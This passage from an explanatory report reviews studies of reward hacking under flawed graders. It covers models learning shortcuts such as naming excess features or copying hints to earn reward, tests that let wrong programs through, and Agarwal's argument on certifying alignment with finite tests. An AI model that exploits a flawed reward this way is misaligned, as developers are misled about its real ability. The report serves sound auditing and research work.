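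After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra tests had a pass rate on new tasks only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained without them. The 95% upper bound was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the limit for calling the effect small. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, though the experiment could have missed a moderate rise for one of them.

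The original tests let errors through. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, a detailed review classed 47.6% as truly wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%, allowing for errors clustering by task). The remaining failures had other causes, such as mistakes in the extra tests. Reward was also 8.37 percentage points higher under the original tests without a matching gain in ability, so a developer who relied on the training reward would have overestimated the models.

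*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports more damage in a setting where the researchers could calculate the true score exactly. The task was to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming the request's relevant features. The policies cover only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can determine the relevant features for each one. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on deliberately flawed rewards and scored the same explanations with the exact method.

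One flawed reward checked whether the named features were enough to explain the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to name too many. At the end of training, the flawed reward averaged 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.871. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the flawed reward did worse than the true score in all ten runs, and clearly worse in seven. But the loss was much smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain why.

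These rewards are scores on a scale, so our definition of soundness doesn't apply to them directly. The closest equivalent to accepting a wrong answer is giving a score above the true one. But the size of the overestimate predicted the damage poorly. A better predictor was how often the flawed reward gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, which the researchers could measure before training. A language-model judge that made this mistake in only 9% of comparisons caused no measurable harm.

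Model size and training length alone can't explain why these results differ. Moya and colleagues' model was smaller than any of Zhang's and still went almost completely wrong, and Arunkumar and colleagues trained for only 150 steps.

A more likely explanation is that in both harmful experiments, one simple habit, either copying the hint or naming more features, earned the reward on every question. The errors in MBPP, by contrast, were specific to particular tasks. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. A model rewarded for one of these programs learned little that would help it pass another task's tests. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly.

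The way rewards are compared may also have mattered. In Zhang's runs, a wrong program that passed got the same reward as a correct one, so the training algorithm, GRPO, did not favor the wrong one. By contrast, Arunkumar and colleagues' flawed reward could score an overlong explanation above a precise one. But equal rewards don't always protect a model, because Moya and colleagues' grader also rewarded correct and wrong answers equally.

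Zhang's result is reassuring about small models and short Python tasks, but it doesn't show that a stronger model would fail to find a common shortcut. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' comparisons, an initially weak model was barely affected by the flawed reward, but the same model with better initial training learned to exploit it. When auditors find several wrong answers that the grader accepted, they should therefore check whether one strategy would produce such answers on many tasks. If so, repairing the grader is more urgent than the current error rate suggests.

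### Can a finite number of tests ever be enough?

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no fast procedure can certify every well-behaved AI system, and only those, if good behaviour must hold for unlimited inputs. In one of the paper's two main theorems, the obstacle is that a fast procedure can run a system on only finitely many inputs, and a badly behaved system could give the same outputs as a well-behaved one on all of them.

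Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a fixed threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those values. If no test falls in that range, the tests can't distinguish the two systems.

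A sound grader can give the same verdict on every test as a grader that accepts some untested wrong answer. A procedure that only runs graders cannot distinguish the two, so it either certifies the unsound one or refuses to certify the sound one.

But the theorem doesn't hold for a procedure that can read the code. Agarwal's definitions give the procedure the system itself, including its parameters, whereas the proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the test outputs. In the example, a procedure that reads the threshold can compare it with 0.05 and be right about every system of this kind without running any tests. Similarly, someone who reads the code of a grader that compares the whole text with "42" can prove it sound for infinitely many texts.

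An experiment in Agarwal's own paper uses interval bound propagation, which calculates from a neural network's parameters, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce for a whole region of inputs. For a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, the method certified a region that covered 49% of the target area and contained infinitely many points. It was inconclusive for the larger regions. The calculated ranges may have been too wide, or the network may have broken the rule somewhere, but neither problem comes from testing too few inputs.

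Agarwal's other main theorem does apply to procedures that read code. It relies on Rice's theorem and on the NP-completeness of checking ReLU networks, so, like those results, it does not rule out proofs about individual graders.

A developer's conclusions therefore depend partly on access to the grader's code. If a company offers a judge only as an online service, its customers can send it answers but can't inspect it, and Agarwal's argument about finite tests applies to them. Developers who have the code may be able to prove something about part of the grader even when they can't prove the whole grader sound. For instance, they could prove that the program extracting the final answer never changes a digit, and then test only the judge.

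### Wording the result

Xu and colleagues describe an answer that passes incomplete checks as "non-falsified", which does not mean it is correct. Likewise, a grader that has passed every test so far has not been shown to be unsound, but calling it "sound" or "verified" claims much more. The table suggests wording for the usual kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Justified statement |
|---|---|
| The grader accepted one answer that is certainly wrong | The grader is unsound. |
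| It rejected 3,000 independently drawn wrong answers from model M | With 95% confidence, it accepts fewer than 0.1% of M's wrong answers to these tasks. |
| Three runs of attacker X found no accepted error | Attacker X found no accepted error in three runs, with this information and this many attempts. |
| None of 300 randomly chosen answers that it accepted at step 2,000 of training was wrong | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the answers it accepted at that step were wrong. |
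| A proof covers every input that can reach it | The grader is sound, under the assumptions of the proof. |

Each statement also needs the grader's version and settings, and an explanation of how the testers decided which answers were wrong. If another language model judged the answers, its mistakes limit the result too. The two statistical bounds assume that the testers chose the sample size in advance and report every test. If they run ten tests and publish only the one without errors, the stated confidence is false.

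If a test finds a wrong answer that the grader accepted, the developers can repair the grader and test it again. They should report both the error and the repair. They should also draw new answers for the next test, because a repaired grader will naturally pass a test whose answers the developers already know.
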